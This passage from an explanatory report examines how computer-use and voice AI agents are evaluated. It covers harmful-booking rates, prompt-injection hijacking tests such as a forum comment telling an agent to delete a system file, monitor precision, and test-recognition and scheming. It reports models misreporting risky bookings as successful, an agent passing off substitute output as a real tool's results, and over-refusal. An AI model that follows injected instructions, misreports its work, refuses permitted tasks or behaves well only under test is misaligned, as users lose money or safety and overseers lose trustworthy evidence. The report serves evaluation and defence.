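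| Qwen3.8-Max, high reasoning | 47.3% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, October version, high reasoning | 17.5% | 93.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low reasoning | 3.6% | 83.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high reasoning | 0.2% | 24.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low reasoning | 0.0% | 78.4% |
| Claude Opus 5, high reasoning | 0.2% | 41.8% |

The low harm rates look different alongside the right-hand column. At high reasoning, GPT-6.1 Sol almost never made a harmful booking, mainly because it kept looping until it ran out of steps. Claude Opus 5.5 seems to have been more deliberately cautious, but it still stopped without booking in about a fifth of the harmless tasks. Of the Anthropic and OpenAI models, GPT-6.1 Sol at low reasoning best balanced avoiding harmful bookings with completing harmless tasks, though a test without the harmless twins would have ranked it last among them.

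These rates aren't comparable with Operator's 13%, because every harmful scenario contains a trap and ordinary errands usually don't. The tasks are also artificial and only in English. They are more useful for finding out why models fail.

Most of the failures didn't come from missing information. The general-purpose models outside the Claude and GPT families opened the page with the important fact in at least 99.3% of the runs where the task led them to it. When the user stated the danger in one sentence, these models' rate of harmful actions fell to between 1.1% and 22%. The same sentence reduced harmful actions much less when it appeared in an email on the screen. Similarly, Xiao and colleagues found that danger in a picture prompted less caution than danger in words.

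Zhou and colleagues also showed models the relevant pages and asked whether to proceed. With extended reasoning, the models said to stop in 90% to 97% of the harmful cases. Yet when they did the tasks themselves, they carried out 18% to 51% of the harmful actions. In more than four-fifths of the cases where they did so, they had said to stop when asked. Some noted the danger in their reasoning, made the booking anyway and told the user that everything had gone well. Testing whether a model recognises a danger is therefore not enough, and evaluators also need to observe it doing the task.

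In a related test, Zhou and colleagues found the same problem when they replaced the safety limits with ordinary ones, such as a maximum price of £250 for a tour. When the limit appeared only on the screen, a DeepSeek model broke it 92.6% of the time with extended reasoning and every time without. A developer might first notice this weakness as repeated overspending and treat it as a minor quality problem, although it could also put someone in danger.

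Having the model check its own work helped only a little. Just before the final click, the researchers asked the same DeepSeek model whether the action should go ahead. Harmful bookings fell by about 5 percentage points without extended reasoning and 12 points with it. The model often overlooked facts it had read several screens earlier.

A person asked to confirm the booking might overlook them too. The final page shows a hot tub session and a client's name, and the user may never have seen her record. For tasks like these, a useful confirmation would have to show the relevant facts together, and testers would have to check that it did. Otherwise, users could still approve the wrong booking even if Operator's recall rose from 92% to 100%.

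## Measuring resistance to hostile instructions on the screen

A model that makes few mistakes of its own can still harm an honest user by following a prompt injection. These attacks are especially hard to keep out of screen control because the model receives everything in one picture. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) points out that a screenshot has no boundary between an application's own menus and text that a stranger may have written. A click can land on a toolbar or on a button that the attacker controls.

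### Building a test

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, since succeeded by CAISI, published a study of these attacks, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The study calls the basic unit of a test a hijacking scenario. The user gives the model a legitimate task, and while doing it, the model comes across instructions to do something harmful. The attack succeeds if the model completes the harmful task.

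*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) presents 864 tests of this kind for screen control, made by combining nine user tasks with 24 harmful goals and writing four versions of each pair. In one type, the user asks the model to install software with help from a forum page, where a comment contains an instruction to delete a system file. The model works on a simulated computer with copies of real websites, so a successful attack does no lasting damage. Afterwards, a program checks whether the file is still there. The researchers preferred this to using another AI model as the judge, since a hostile instruction could mislead that model too.

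Testers should also run each task without the hostile instruction, because they could otherwise count an ordinary mistake as a successful attack. Operator, for example, sometimes emailed the wrong person when nobody was attacking it. Testers should also measure how often the model completes the user's task, since a model that does nothing will never follow a hostile instruction. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of models that use software tools, attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 had a success rate of zero under its default instructions, but the model had often put off financial actions because the request left out details. The researchers then told it that it had enough information to act, which made the test more informative.

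The measured success rate also depends on what counts as a successful attack. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) usually counted an attack as successful only if the model carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts, but its reported attack success rate was 8.5% because its reply gave no sign of the action in only about half of those cases. The 8.5% covers attacks that a user would probably miss. A developer deciding whether to let the model make payments would also want the 16% figure, since a user who notices a payment afterwards may not get the money back.

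### Operator's 31 scenarios

OpenAI tested Operator on 31 scenarios whose outcome a program could check. With no safeguards, the model followed the hostile instructions 62% of the time. The rate was 47% when its prompt was the only protection, and 23% in the final model.

The final figure of 23% corresponds to about seven of the 31 scenarios, which gives a rough 95% interval of 11% to 40%. The drop from 62% to 23%, about 12 scenarios, is unlikely to be chance. When OpenAI moved Operator to its o3 model in May 2025, it reported that susceptibility had fallen to 20%, but that is a difference of about one scenario and could be chance.

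OpenAI chose the scenarios because older versions of the model had failed them at some point. They are therefore much harder than ordinary browsing, and 23% is not the chance that a user's task goes wrong. They also cover only attacks OpenAI knew about when it designed the safeguards, so the model could do considerably worse against a new attack.

The count also gives all 31 scenarios equal weight. When OpenAI reviewed the results by hand, it found only one example it considered truly concerning, which a separate monitor caught. This is reassuring about the known attacks, but it depends on OpenAI's judgement of what is concerning.

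### Old attacks and new ones

The January 2025 study shows how much a score can depend on who wrote the attacks. CAISI tested the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released with screen control three months earlier, though in this study the model used software tools instead of a screen. It resisted known attacks much better than the previous version. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using some of the tasks to write them and others to score them. The success rate rose from 11% for the best old attack to 81% for the best new one.

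The testers wrote the new attacks for a simulated office, but the attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, including a bank. A developer that reran only its old attacks would have seen the improvement without finding this weakness.

Recent results for screen control vary just as widely. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* reports that attacks in earlier papers succeeded 42% to 98% of the time, mostly on since-retired models. Its researchers recreated the techniques by hand, and none of their 140 multi-step attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded. But when Liao and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 with the 50 attacks that had worked best on earlier models, 25 succeeded.

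These results are compatible because the attacks and tasks were different. Zero successes in 140 attempts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2% for attacks of that kind, but it is little evidence of how often someone who studies the newest model and keeps adjusting their attacks would succeed. Liao and colleagues' 50% figure comes from cases chosen because they were dangerous.

Dziemian and colleagues found that an attack's success rate also depends on which model it originally beat. They ran a public competition and then tried a selection of the successful attacks on every model. The attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, which is much less resistant, worked on Opus 4.5. A test set collected from weak models can therefore make a strong one look almost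 invulnerable.

Even a thorough search for attacks can miss a weakness if every attack has the same kind of goal. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks that try to make models abandon the user's request with attacks that ask for something close to it. For example, a user asks for a workshop announcement, and the attacker wants one that looks right but gives the starting time as 11 a.m. instead of the 10 a.m. in the notes.

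On language tasks with three attempts each, Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model specially trained to resist prompt injection, failed 3.2% of the time against the standard attacks. Its failure rate was 36.7% when the attacker wanted a plausible wrong answer and 18.4% when the attacker wanted a harmful one. Changing the attacker's goal also changed how the models ranked. Gong and colleagues didn't test screen control, but an attacker could pursue many similar goals there, such as getting the model to book the right hotel for the wrong night. Testers who look only for dramatic failures, such as deleted files, would miss these errors.

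### Repeated attempts

Even a low success rate per attempt can add up to a high risk, because someone who can send one hostile email can usually send a hundred. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is often wrong. CAISI tried attacks with five harmful goals, and on average they succeeded in 57% of cases with one attempt at each scenario and 80% with 25 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always have succeeded, so some scenarios must have been much more resistant than others.

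The 1% could likewise mean that every scenario fails on average once in 100 runs. An attacker who tried any one of them 100 times would then have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Or one scenario in 100 could fail every time while the rest never do, and repeating the attacks would leave the rate at 1%. Testers can tell which is closer to the truth only by running each scenario many times and reporting its results separately.

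Reporting results separately for each goal is also useful because the goals differ in severity. CAISI's five goals ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Stealing the files succeeded less often than average, but CAISI warned against dismissing it, since one success would be disastrous. Running a malicious program was both dangerous and often successful.

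The public competition shows how different the same model can look under different ways of counting. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, without knowing which model was which. Here are the results for the models with the lowest and highest rates:

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Successful share of all attempts | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Share of the 37 scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded | 35% | 100% |
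| Success rate of attacks that had already worked on some model | 2.5% | 45% |

The 0.5% and 35% figures come from the same attacks on Opus 4.5. Most attempts failed, but about 12,000 attempts were enough to break 13 of the 37 scenarios. Successes against all the models also kept accumulating at a fairly steady pace, so the participants hadn't run out of attacks that worked.

For screen control, the average success rate of attacks across the models was 3.13%, with a 95% interval of 2.96% to 3.31%. The interval is narrow because there were so many attempts, but a few skilled participants produced a large share of the successes. The attempts therefore weren't independent, and a different group of people could easily have got a result outside the interval. Opus 4.5 was unusual in being more vulnerable when controlling a screen (1.1%) than when using software tools (0.6%).

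Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause. Real attackers rarely know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper limit for attacks within a single exchange. They don't claim to measure how often such attacks succeed in practice.

Developers can make their results easier to interpret by stating how many attempts they allowed. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), the report on a small model that uses tools, describes 949 scenarios in which another AI model could revise its attack up to six times. But any fixed set of attacks goes out of date. This is partly why CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends competitions, in which people look for new weaknesses in each new model. Gray Swan, the company that ran the red-teaming competition, had repeated it several times by August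 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

### Attacks that the model never meets

A hostile instruction on a web page can't affect a model that never reaches the page. While preparing their tests, Liao and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o often failed to find the page with the hostile instruction. Counting those runs as successful resistance would have made the model seem safer than it was, so they started most of their tests with the model already on the page.

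They also ran 50 of the most dangerous cases from the beginning of the task, which allows a comparison:

| System | Success rate when the model starts at the hostile content | Success rate when the model starts at the beginning |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 46% | 10% |
| Operator, with a user who approves everything | 94% | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 50% |

Getting lost explains only part of the difference. With a user who approved everything, the attack succeeded in 21 of the 50 cases. Operator failed to reach the hostile content in 11, reached the instruction and ignored it in 16, and tried to obey but couldn't finish in two. Leaving out the 11 cases where it never reached the content raises the attack's success rate from 42% to 54%, which is still far below 94%.

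How the researchers chose the cases probably explains some of the rest. They picked those with the highest success rates in the earlier tests, which started at the hostile content and counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of three runs. Cases chosen for an extreme result tend to give less extreme results when retested, even if the model hasn't changed.

The rate from the beginning of the task is closer to what a user faces today, while the rate at the hostile content is a better warning about a later model that navigates more easily. Claude Opus 4.5 got lost in only two of 46 cases from the same set, and the attack succeeded in 38 of the 46 (83%). A developer that publishes only one rate should at least say in how many cases the model never reached the hostile content.

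### The monitor and its false alarms

OpenAI also gave Operator a monitor, a separate model that checks the screen and pauses the task if it detects a suspected prompt injection. On 77 attempts collected from red teaming, the monitor had a recall of 99% and a precision of 90%. The one attempt it missed was a borderline case that Operator didn't fall for. The monitor also raised 46 false alarms on 13,704 harmless screens from normal use, or about one in 300.

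After red teamers discovered new attacks in one session, OpenAI raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99% in a day. Being able to update the monitor this quickly is an advantage over retraining the main model. But the monitor had been missing about a fifth of the attacks in that test until people reported them to OpenAI. Criminals won't report theirs, so the monitor's recall on attacks invented since its last update could be closer to 79% than to 99%.

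As with GPT-4o's voice monitor, the 90% precision is unlikely to hold in normal use, where hostile screens are much rarer than in a test. If one screen in 10,000 is hostile, a million screens include 100 hostile ones, and the monitor catches 99 of them. At the false-alarm rate OpenAI measured, it also raises about 3,360 alarms on the 999,900 harmless screens, so only about 3% of its alarms are true. For half of them to be true, the monitor would have to cut its false-alarm rate by a factor of about 34 while still catching as many attacks.

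Hostile screens may be rarer than that. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. If screens were hostile at that rate, only about one alarm in 420 would be correct.

This estimate could be too low, because the researchers searched only for known phrases and couldn't look inside private inboxes, where attackers can choose their targets. It could also be too high. About 70% of the instructions they found were in parts of a page that browsers never display, so a model that only reads screenshots wouldn't see them. Site owners had written most of the instructions found in the main search, often to stop AI systems from copying their content. A developer needs to know how often its own model's users encounter screens with hostile instructions,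 and can start to estimate that only from real use.

A low share of true alarms matters because each false alarm interrupts a task. If a task involves 50 screens and false alarms occur independently, about 15% of ordinary tasks would have at least one. Seip and colleagues warn that people who see repeated security prompts start approving them without checking, a problem security researchers have known about for years.

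On the full set of tests by Liao and colleagues, attacks on Operator succeeded 7.6% of the time if the user stopped the task at every relevant warning and 30.9% if the user approved everything. If the user heeded half the warnings, the rate would be roughly 19%. In the 50 dangerous cases run from the beginning, the prompt-injection monitor stopped 30 attacks, while requests for permission stopped three. This fits what OpenAI said when it moved Operator to o3 without changing the monitor, which it called the "primary layer of defense." Most of Operator's measured resistance therefore depended on a warning that users had reason to start ignoring.

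Seip and colleagues tried to avoid the warnings. They split the work between two models and prevented the one that takes actions from seeing any part of the screen that a stranger could have written. The other model can read the whole screen but can't act, and the system checks the information it finds against trusted sources before using it. On tests adapted from Liao and colleagues' set, no attack succeeded and the system completed 86.2% of the tasks, compared with 18.5% for an earlier design. The protection works only if attackers haven't broken into the trusted sites. It also relies on labelling the screen correctly, so testers would need to look for hostile text that the system has mistakenly left visible to the acting model.

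## Reading a low capability score from a limited model

A model that controls the screen can start obeying a hostile instruction and then fail because it clicks on the wrong thing. A test that records only the outcome counts this as a failed attack, even though the model didn't resist it. Dangerous-capability tests have the same weakness. A model that scores 1% may know almost nothing about the task, or it may know what to do but be unable to read a long number on the screen.

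### Why a score can be low

Before relying on a low score, a developer needs to find out what held the model back, because some obstacles can disappear much faster than others:

| Cause | How to check for it | What could raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the knowledge | Ask for the same information in text | A more knowledgeable base model |
| It handles the interface badly | Repeat the task with typed commands or a text version of the page | Better vision, or a tool that avoids the screen |
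| It declines the task | Test a version trained not to refuse | A jailbreak, or training that weakens refusals |
| The testers haven't brought out what it can do | Try other prompts, other tools and more attempts | A user with a better prompt, and no new model |

Several of these causes can lower the same score. A lack of knowledge is the most reassuring cause, because it usually lasts until the developer trains a better base model. A clumsy interface might last only until the next product update. If the testers haven't found the right prompt, the released model already has the ability.

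Refusals are easy to mistake for inability. OpenAI found that ChatGPT agent did worse than o3 on social bias test questions that gave enough information to answer them, mostly because it refused to answer. For several biology tests, the company therefore used a "helpful-only" version trained not to refuse.

### What stopped Operator

OpenAI ran Operator's biology and autonomy tests before adding safeguards, and the failures it describes are mostly errors in reading and typing. The biology test measured whether the model could complete a key step in laboratory work using outside tools and services, such as design software or a supplier's website. The model succeeded 1% of the time.

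In one task, Operator had to find a record in a public database and copy the first 60 characters of a genetic sequence. It reached the right page in all ten attempts but failed each time because it misread or miscounted the characters. OpenAI suggested that unfamiliarity with molecular biology might also have lowered the overall score, but in this task it didn't stop the model from finding the right page.

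The 1% score is hard to reconcile with the three tasks OpenAI presented as representative. Operator passed one in two of ten attempts, another in none and the third in all ten, or 40% overall. If every task had ten attempts, those 12 successes alone would be 1% of the attempts on 120 tasks. Either the full set was very large and Operator failed almost everything else, or OpenAI calculated the 1% in some other way. The three examples show how the model failed, but not how often each kind of failure occurred.

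The autonomy test gives a clearer comparison. OpenAI ran each task ten times on a desktop computer, with a limit of 400 steps, and then repeated the tasks with more detailed prompts. It also listed GPT-4o's results with software tools instead of a screen, where it had them:

| Task | Operator | Operator, better prompts | GPT-4o, no screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a digital wallet | 10% | 30% | 86% |
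| Start a server from a prepared package | 0% | 90% | Not available |
| Find an access key stored on the computer | 0% | 0% | 32% |
| Set up a simple online service, given a key | 20% | 80% | 18% |
| Rent computing hardware, up to payment | 60% | 80% | Not available |
| Load and run a language model | 0% | 0% | Not available |

Operator was built from GPT-4o, so it probably had the knowledge to create a wallet, but it had trouble with long, random-looking strings such as wallet addresses. It almost always retyped them from the screen instead of copying and pasting them. It also made mistakes in text editors and sometimes spent the rest of its steps trying to fix them. But Operator did about as well as GPT-4o at setting up the online service, even without the better prompts, so working through the screen didn't always hurt its performance.

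OpenAI rated Operator's autonomy as low because it didn't score above 10% on all the main tasks. The rating was reasonable for the product, since a model that can rent a computer but can't run anything on it isn't very autonomous. It was much weaker as a forecast because it depended partly on Operator's poor reading and typing.

The same caution applies to the o3 version of Operator, which kept o3's ratings partly because OpenAI found that it did worse than o3 on biology tests. The score of o3 itself is a better guide to what a later version might do, because the base model may already have knowledge that the screen-control version fails to use.

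### How small improvements add up

A task with many steps can turn a small weakness into almost certain failure. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of them must succeed, and each has the same independent chance of success, *p*. The chance of completing the task is *p*^10:

| Success rate per step | Success rate for the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 98% | 82% |

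A model's score on whole tasks can rise from 11% in one release to 82% in the next because the model has become more reliable at steps it could already do most of the time. A developer that measured only whole tasks might wrongly conclude that the model had suddenly acquired a new ability.

Improving a single step can be enough to raise a low score sharply. Copying 60 characters is itself a chain of 60 small steps. If the model reads each character correctly 95% of the time, it copies the whole string correctly in only about 5% of attempts. At 99% per character, it succeeds in about 55%. Someone using the model to read ordinary web pages might hardly notice the improvement.

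Suppose that copying this string is the last of ten steps and that the model completes each of the other nine 98% of the time. The better reading raises its success rate on the whole task from about 4% to 46%. If it learned to copy and paste perfectly, the rate would be 83%, without any improvement in its vision or its knowledge of biology.

The steps in a real task aren't independent, because one mistake can lead to others, as it did when Operator kept trying to repair its own typing. A model can also notice a mistake and try again. If it succeeds at each step 80% of the time, notices half its failures and gets one more try at those, its success rate per step rises to 88%. Over ten steps, this raises the whole-task rate from 11% to 28%, so better error correction can have much the same effect as better vision.

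About six months after Operator's release, OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent a terminal (a window for typed commands) as well as a browser. A terminal can pass a long string between programs without the model having to read it. OpenAI reports that the agent got a perfect score in nearly every run of a DNA design task that required writing code. Operator took a different test, so comparing the two scores doesn't measure the improvement. In another task, the agent failed to install or run a specialised biology program, so the terminal didn't remove every practical obstacle.

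### Scoring each step

A developer can get earlier warning by recording which steps the model completes. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 0% in 100 trials of its autonomy tasks, but that the model completed individual steps in most runs, such as logging into a remote machine. The score would also have been 0% if the model had failed at the first step every time, but a later model would then be much further from success.

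A task gives the most useful warning when one step accounts for nearly all the failures. For example, Operator scored 0 out of 10 on the database task, but when each step is scored separately, it gets 10 out of 10 for finding the page and 0 out of 10 for copying the text. From this, the developer knows to repeat the test as soon as the model reads better or gains a way to copy text.

OpenAI used a more elaborate version of this method to test ChatGPT agent's hacking ability. The agent and two earlier models tried to steal data from a simulated online retailer, first with only the goal, then with a rough plan, and finally with part of the code needed for the attack. Without help, the models found two of the retailer's servers but got little further. With the plan, they reliably found the login page and a working password, then got stuck. With the partial code, all three completed the attack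 with high accuracy. The models therefore mostly lacked the ability to devise the attack, which is more reassuring than if they had been able to devise it but failed because of small errors, such as mistyping the password.

Partial scores can also mislead. ChatGPT agent found one username more often than the other models, but probably by guessing it instead of breaking into the server that held it. OpenAI left some necessary steps out of the scoring because it couldn't measure them automatically. In GPT-4o's autonomy test, a few runs passed the automatic check even though the model had skipped an essential part of the task. Someone needs to read a sample of the runs, especially when a new model suddenly starts passing a step.

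The same method works for prompt injection. Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *WASP*, tested web agents on copies of a forum and a site for sharing code. They recorded separately whether an attack diverted the agent from the user's task and whether the agent achieved the attacker's goal. These are results from 84 tests per model, all with some defence against the attacks:

| Model | Started following the attack | Achieved the attacker's goal | Goals achieved as a share of attacks started |
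|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.6% | 1.2% | 5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 33.3% | 2.4% | 7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.2% | 2.4% | 5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.0% | 3.6% | 7% |
| o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% | 19% |

Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence". When they examined GPT-4o's actions by hand, they found that it often started to follow the attacker's instructions and then clicked on something irrelevant. If a later version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet started following attacks equally often but completed 80% of those it started, the attack success rate would rise from 3.6% to 40%, even though the model would be no easier to divert.

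Something like this seems to have happened since. In tests by Liao and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 rarely got lost, and most attacks on it succeeded. Those attacks were different and unusually effective, so the increase doesn't directly measure progress, but it suggests that developers can't rely for long on an agent's clumsiness to protect it.

The first column is less certain than the second, because GPT-4o judged whether an agent had started following an attack, while a program checked whether it had finished. The program connecting a model to the browser also affected the results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which worked from screenshots, completed only 2% of ordinary tasks on these sites, compared with 19% for GPT-4o with a text description of each page. Claude used many of its actions opening the browser and typing addresses. In one set-up, Evtimov and colleagues left out o1 because it didn't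 write its actions in the format the program required. Counting those runs would have made one of the strongest models look nearly harmless.

### Better prompts in an unfamiliar mode

Elicitation is especially difficult in a new mode because testers haven't yet learned its weaknesses. OpenAI wrote its more detailed prompts after seeing where Operator struggled. Telling a model to copy and paste could keep it from failing a task on a screen, but would be pointless for a text model.

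The improvement on the server task, from none to nine of ten attempts, is far too large to be chance, but the improvement on the wallet task, from one to three, could easily be. Ten attempts are also too few to establish that a model can't do something, because ten failures in a row are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 26%.

A jump from 0% to 90% should also make testers less confident in their other 0% scores. If one round of better prompts raised a score that much, another round might help the model find the access key. But a very detailed prompt can do part of the work for the model, so the 90% may overstate what the model could do for someone who doesn't know the solution. Developers should publish the scores with and without help and describe the help they gave.

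A score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. In ChatGPT agent's hacking tests, OpenAI gave the model up to 12 chances at many of the tasks, while Operator's scores are averages over single attempts. If a model has an independent 10% chance of creating a wallet on each try, it has about a 72% chance of doing so at least once in 12 tries. The 72% figure is more relevant when failed attempts have minor consequences and the user can easily tell whether an attempt worked. It is less relevant to copying a genetic sequence, where a mistake might go unnoticed.

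A model can score low because the product changed during testing. Partway through SecureBio's tests of ChatGPT agent, the agent stopped carrying out long chains of searches and calculations and began answering after about 15 seconds. Its scores on two biology tests then fell below o3's. SecureBio noticed and reported the change, but a team that looked only at the final answers could have mistaken the lower scores for a lack of knowledge.

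OpenAI describes its results for ChatGPT agent as a lower bound on what the model can do, because better prompts, further training or longer runs might bring out more. Most scores on dangerous-capability tests should be read this way, although a lower bound can't easily rule out a danger. A low score is more reassuring the further it is below the threshold and the harder the testers have tried to raise it.

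### Persuasion in speech and in text

A mode can also limit a model in ways that have little to do with the model's skill. OpenAI tested GPT-4o's spoken persuasion on more than 3,800 people in US states where forecasters expected no close Senate race. Participants listened to an audio clip or held a conversation, with either GPT-4o or a person speaking. OpenAI measured how their hypothetical party preferences changed.

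In tests of spoken persuasion, GPT-4o's clips had 78% of the effect of the human clips, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of conversations with people. A week later, the effect was 0.8% for the AI conversations and −0.72% for the AI clips, so little of the effect seems to have lasted. OpenAI based its low rating for spoken persuasion on these results, using thresholds it had set in advance.

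These results don't show why GPT-4o was less persuasive. It may have argued badly, held back on political subjects or sounded unnatural, and a better voice would fix only the last of these.

Two years later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models were more persuasive than people, including champion debaters. Participants rated their agreement with a policy before and after a conversation, and the researchers compared the change with that of people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Every conversation was typed, so the result doesn't overturn OpenAI's finding about speech.

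The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 percentage points, and the AI models by 4.6 points more. Expressing both studies as ratios makes them easier to compare:

| AI persuader | Human comparison | Mode | AI effect as a share of the human effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, audio clips | Human audio clips | Voice | 78% |
| GPT-4o, conversations | Conversations with people | Voice | 65% |
| Several models | Ordinary people | Text | About 270% |
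| Several models | Elite debaters | Text | About 155% |
| Several models, limited to human length and speed | Elite debaters after coaching | Text | About 100% |

The last row suggests that the AI models' advantage came from how much they could write. The models averaged 294 words per reply and answered in less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the models write about as much as the debaters, at the same speed, the number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12 and the models' advantage disappeared.

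Speech could impose a similar limit. At about 150 words a minute, a 294-word reply takes roughly two minutes to say, and most listeners would probably interrupt. A more capable model can learn to read a screen accurately but can't make people listen much faster, so OpenAI's low rating for voice might last longer than its low rating for Operator's autonomy.

There are two reasons not to rely on this. First, even with the limits on length and speed, the newer models matched coached champions in text, so a good voice version could easily be more persuasive than GPT-4o was in 2024. Second, a voice can convey warmth or urgency. Hackenburg and colleagues leave speech to future research, but they mention earlier work in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text.

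Elicitation may also explain part of the difference between the two studies. The models in the 2026 study included ChatGPT-4o. The researchers told every model in their opinion studies to focus on providing information, because earlier research had found this strategy the most effective. A developer testing a new voice model should try that strategy along with ones better suited to speech, such as short answers and questions.

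The effects in text also faded. Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. In a separate experiment, an AI model increased charity donations over a control group by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did, but neither detectably affected a new donation about four and a half months later. How often someone talks to the model may therefore matter more than a single conversation, which is a particular concern for a voice assistant that people use every day.

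Newer studies confirm that spoken AI can change opinions, but they don't settle whether it does so better than people. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people talked to a model about feminism. The model argued for one side, argued for the other or had no instruction to take a side, and opinions shifted in favour of feminism even without that instruction. A test that covers only deliberate persuasion would miss this effect. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) found that audio conversations with a model persuaded people more than control conversations did, but only 24 people took part in audio, and they could also read a transcript.

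### Behaviour that a limited model can't show

Some failures don't appear in early tests because they require abilities the model doesn't have yet. When ChatGPT agent couldn't run the specialised biology program, it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the real tool's results. A model that couldn't write a plausible substitute could only have failed more obviously, and testing it would not have shown how it would behave once it could write one.

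Behaving well only during tests is a more serious example. A model has to notice signs of a test, work out what the testers want to see and act differently when those signs are missing. If it can't do all this reliably, it will sometimes misbehave in front of the testers. A model that managed each step half the time would complete all three in about 13% of cases, compared with about 86% if it managed each step 95% of the time.

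Apollo Research tested GPT-4o for some of the underlying abilities. According to OpenAI, the model was good at answering questions about what other people believed, but weak at using such reasoning to carry out a task. It was also weak in scenarios where it had to recognise that its aims differed from its developers' and follow their wishes only under supervision. Apollo concluded that GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming, meaning deceiving or undermining its overseers with disastrous results. Apollo used simple agents and made only a modest effort to elicit the abilities, so these scores are also lower bounds.

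A limited model is easier to test if it can't reliably tell a test from ordinary use. If GPT-4o couldn't do this reliably, its good behaviour in tests was less likely to be put on. But that behaviour is poor evidence about a later model that can tell the difference. Both models might refuse 97% of harmful tasks in a test, but only the later one could be doing so because it recognised the test.

A developer can watch for this change by showing each new model a mix of records from tests and ordinary use and asking it which are which. With 200 records, half of each kind, a model that guessed would usually get between 43% and 57% right. A score well above that would be a reason to make the tests more realistic and trust good results less. The score would still show only what the model can do when asked. Zhou and colleagues' models often made bookings that they recognised as dangerous when asked,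 and a model might likewise recognise a test without using that knowledge.

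## Releasing in stages and finding what the tests missed

A developer has to write its tests before it knows what people will do with a new mode, so OpenAI was guessing when it chose 100 ordinary tasks for Operator. It had better information for GPT-4V, which more than a thousand alpha testers had used in an early version over three months. OpenAI examined a sample of their prompts from July and August 2023. One in five asked for a general explanation or description of an image, with questions such as "who is this?" Looking more closely, OpenAI also found requests about diagnoses, treatments and medication. It used what it learned to refine its tests and safeguards.

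Some problems appear only after longer use or with more people. Someone may come to depend on a voice only after months of daily conversation. Clicking on an advert looks harmless until the same account has done it ten thousand times. Criminals have little reason to attack a mock bank, so a developer learns how hard they will try only when the mode can access real money.

### Choosing the limits of a release

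A staged release involves decisions about who gets access, which tasks to block and what to monitor. Developers have made them quite differently:

| Release | First users | Some of the limits | What the developer examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, 2023 | Nearly 200 blind and low-vision people, and separately over 1,000 alpha testers | Refusals to identify people, warnings about health and safety | Testers' reports and a sample of prompts |
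| GPT-4o voice, 2024 | A limited alpha group | Preset voices only, no singing | The voice in each answer, and transcripts of both sides |
| Claude computer use, October 2024 | Developers generally | Measures against creating social media accounts | Summaries of each user's activity |
| Claude computer use on Macs, March 2026 | Pro and Max subscribers | Permission for each new application | Automatic scans for vulnerabilities |

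The Mac release brought screen control to ordinary subscribers' own computers, 17 months after the developer beta. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Claude gets computer use capabilities in preview* (2026) reports that Claude first looks for a direct connection to a service such as a calendar, and controls the screen only if it doesn't have one. Users could stop Claude at any time, and Anthropic advised them to keep sensitive data away from it. But they could also assign tasks from their phones, and when away from the computer they couldn't see what Claude was doing on it.

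The developer also has to decide what would make it stop or widen the release. The GPT-4V system card gives no error rate at which OpenAI would have stopped or widened its own. Suppose a developer will accept at most one serious mistake in 10,000 tasks, and 200 people each do ten tasks a day. After 15 days, or 30,000 tasks, without a serious mistake, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below its limit, and could let more people in. Five or more serious mistakes in the first week would be a good reason to stop, since a system at the limit would make that many only about 1% of the time. If the results fall in between, the developer could continue with the same group size.

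A rule like this works only if somebody notices the mistakes, and it is no use for harm that takes longer than 15 days to develop. The developer would need a separate rule for slow harms, such as following the first users for six months and limiting the size of the release during that time.

### GPT-4V's early users

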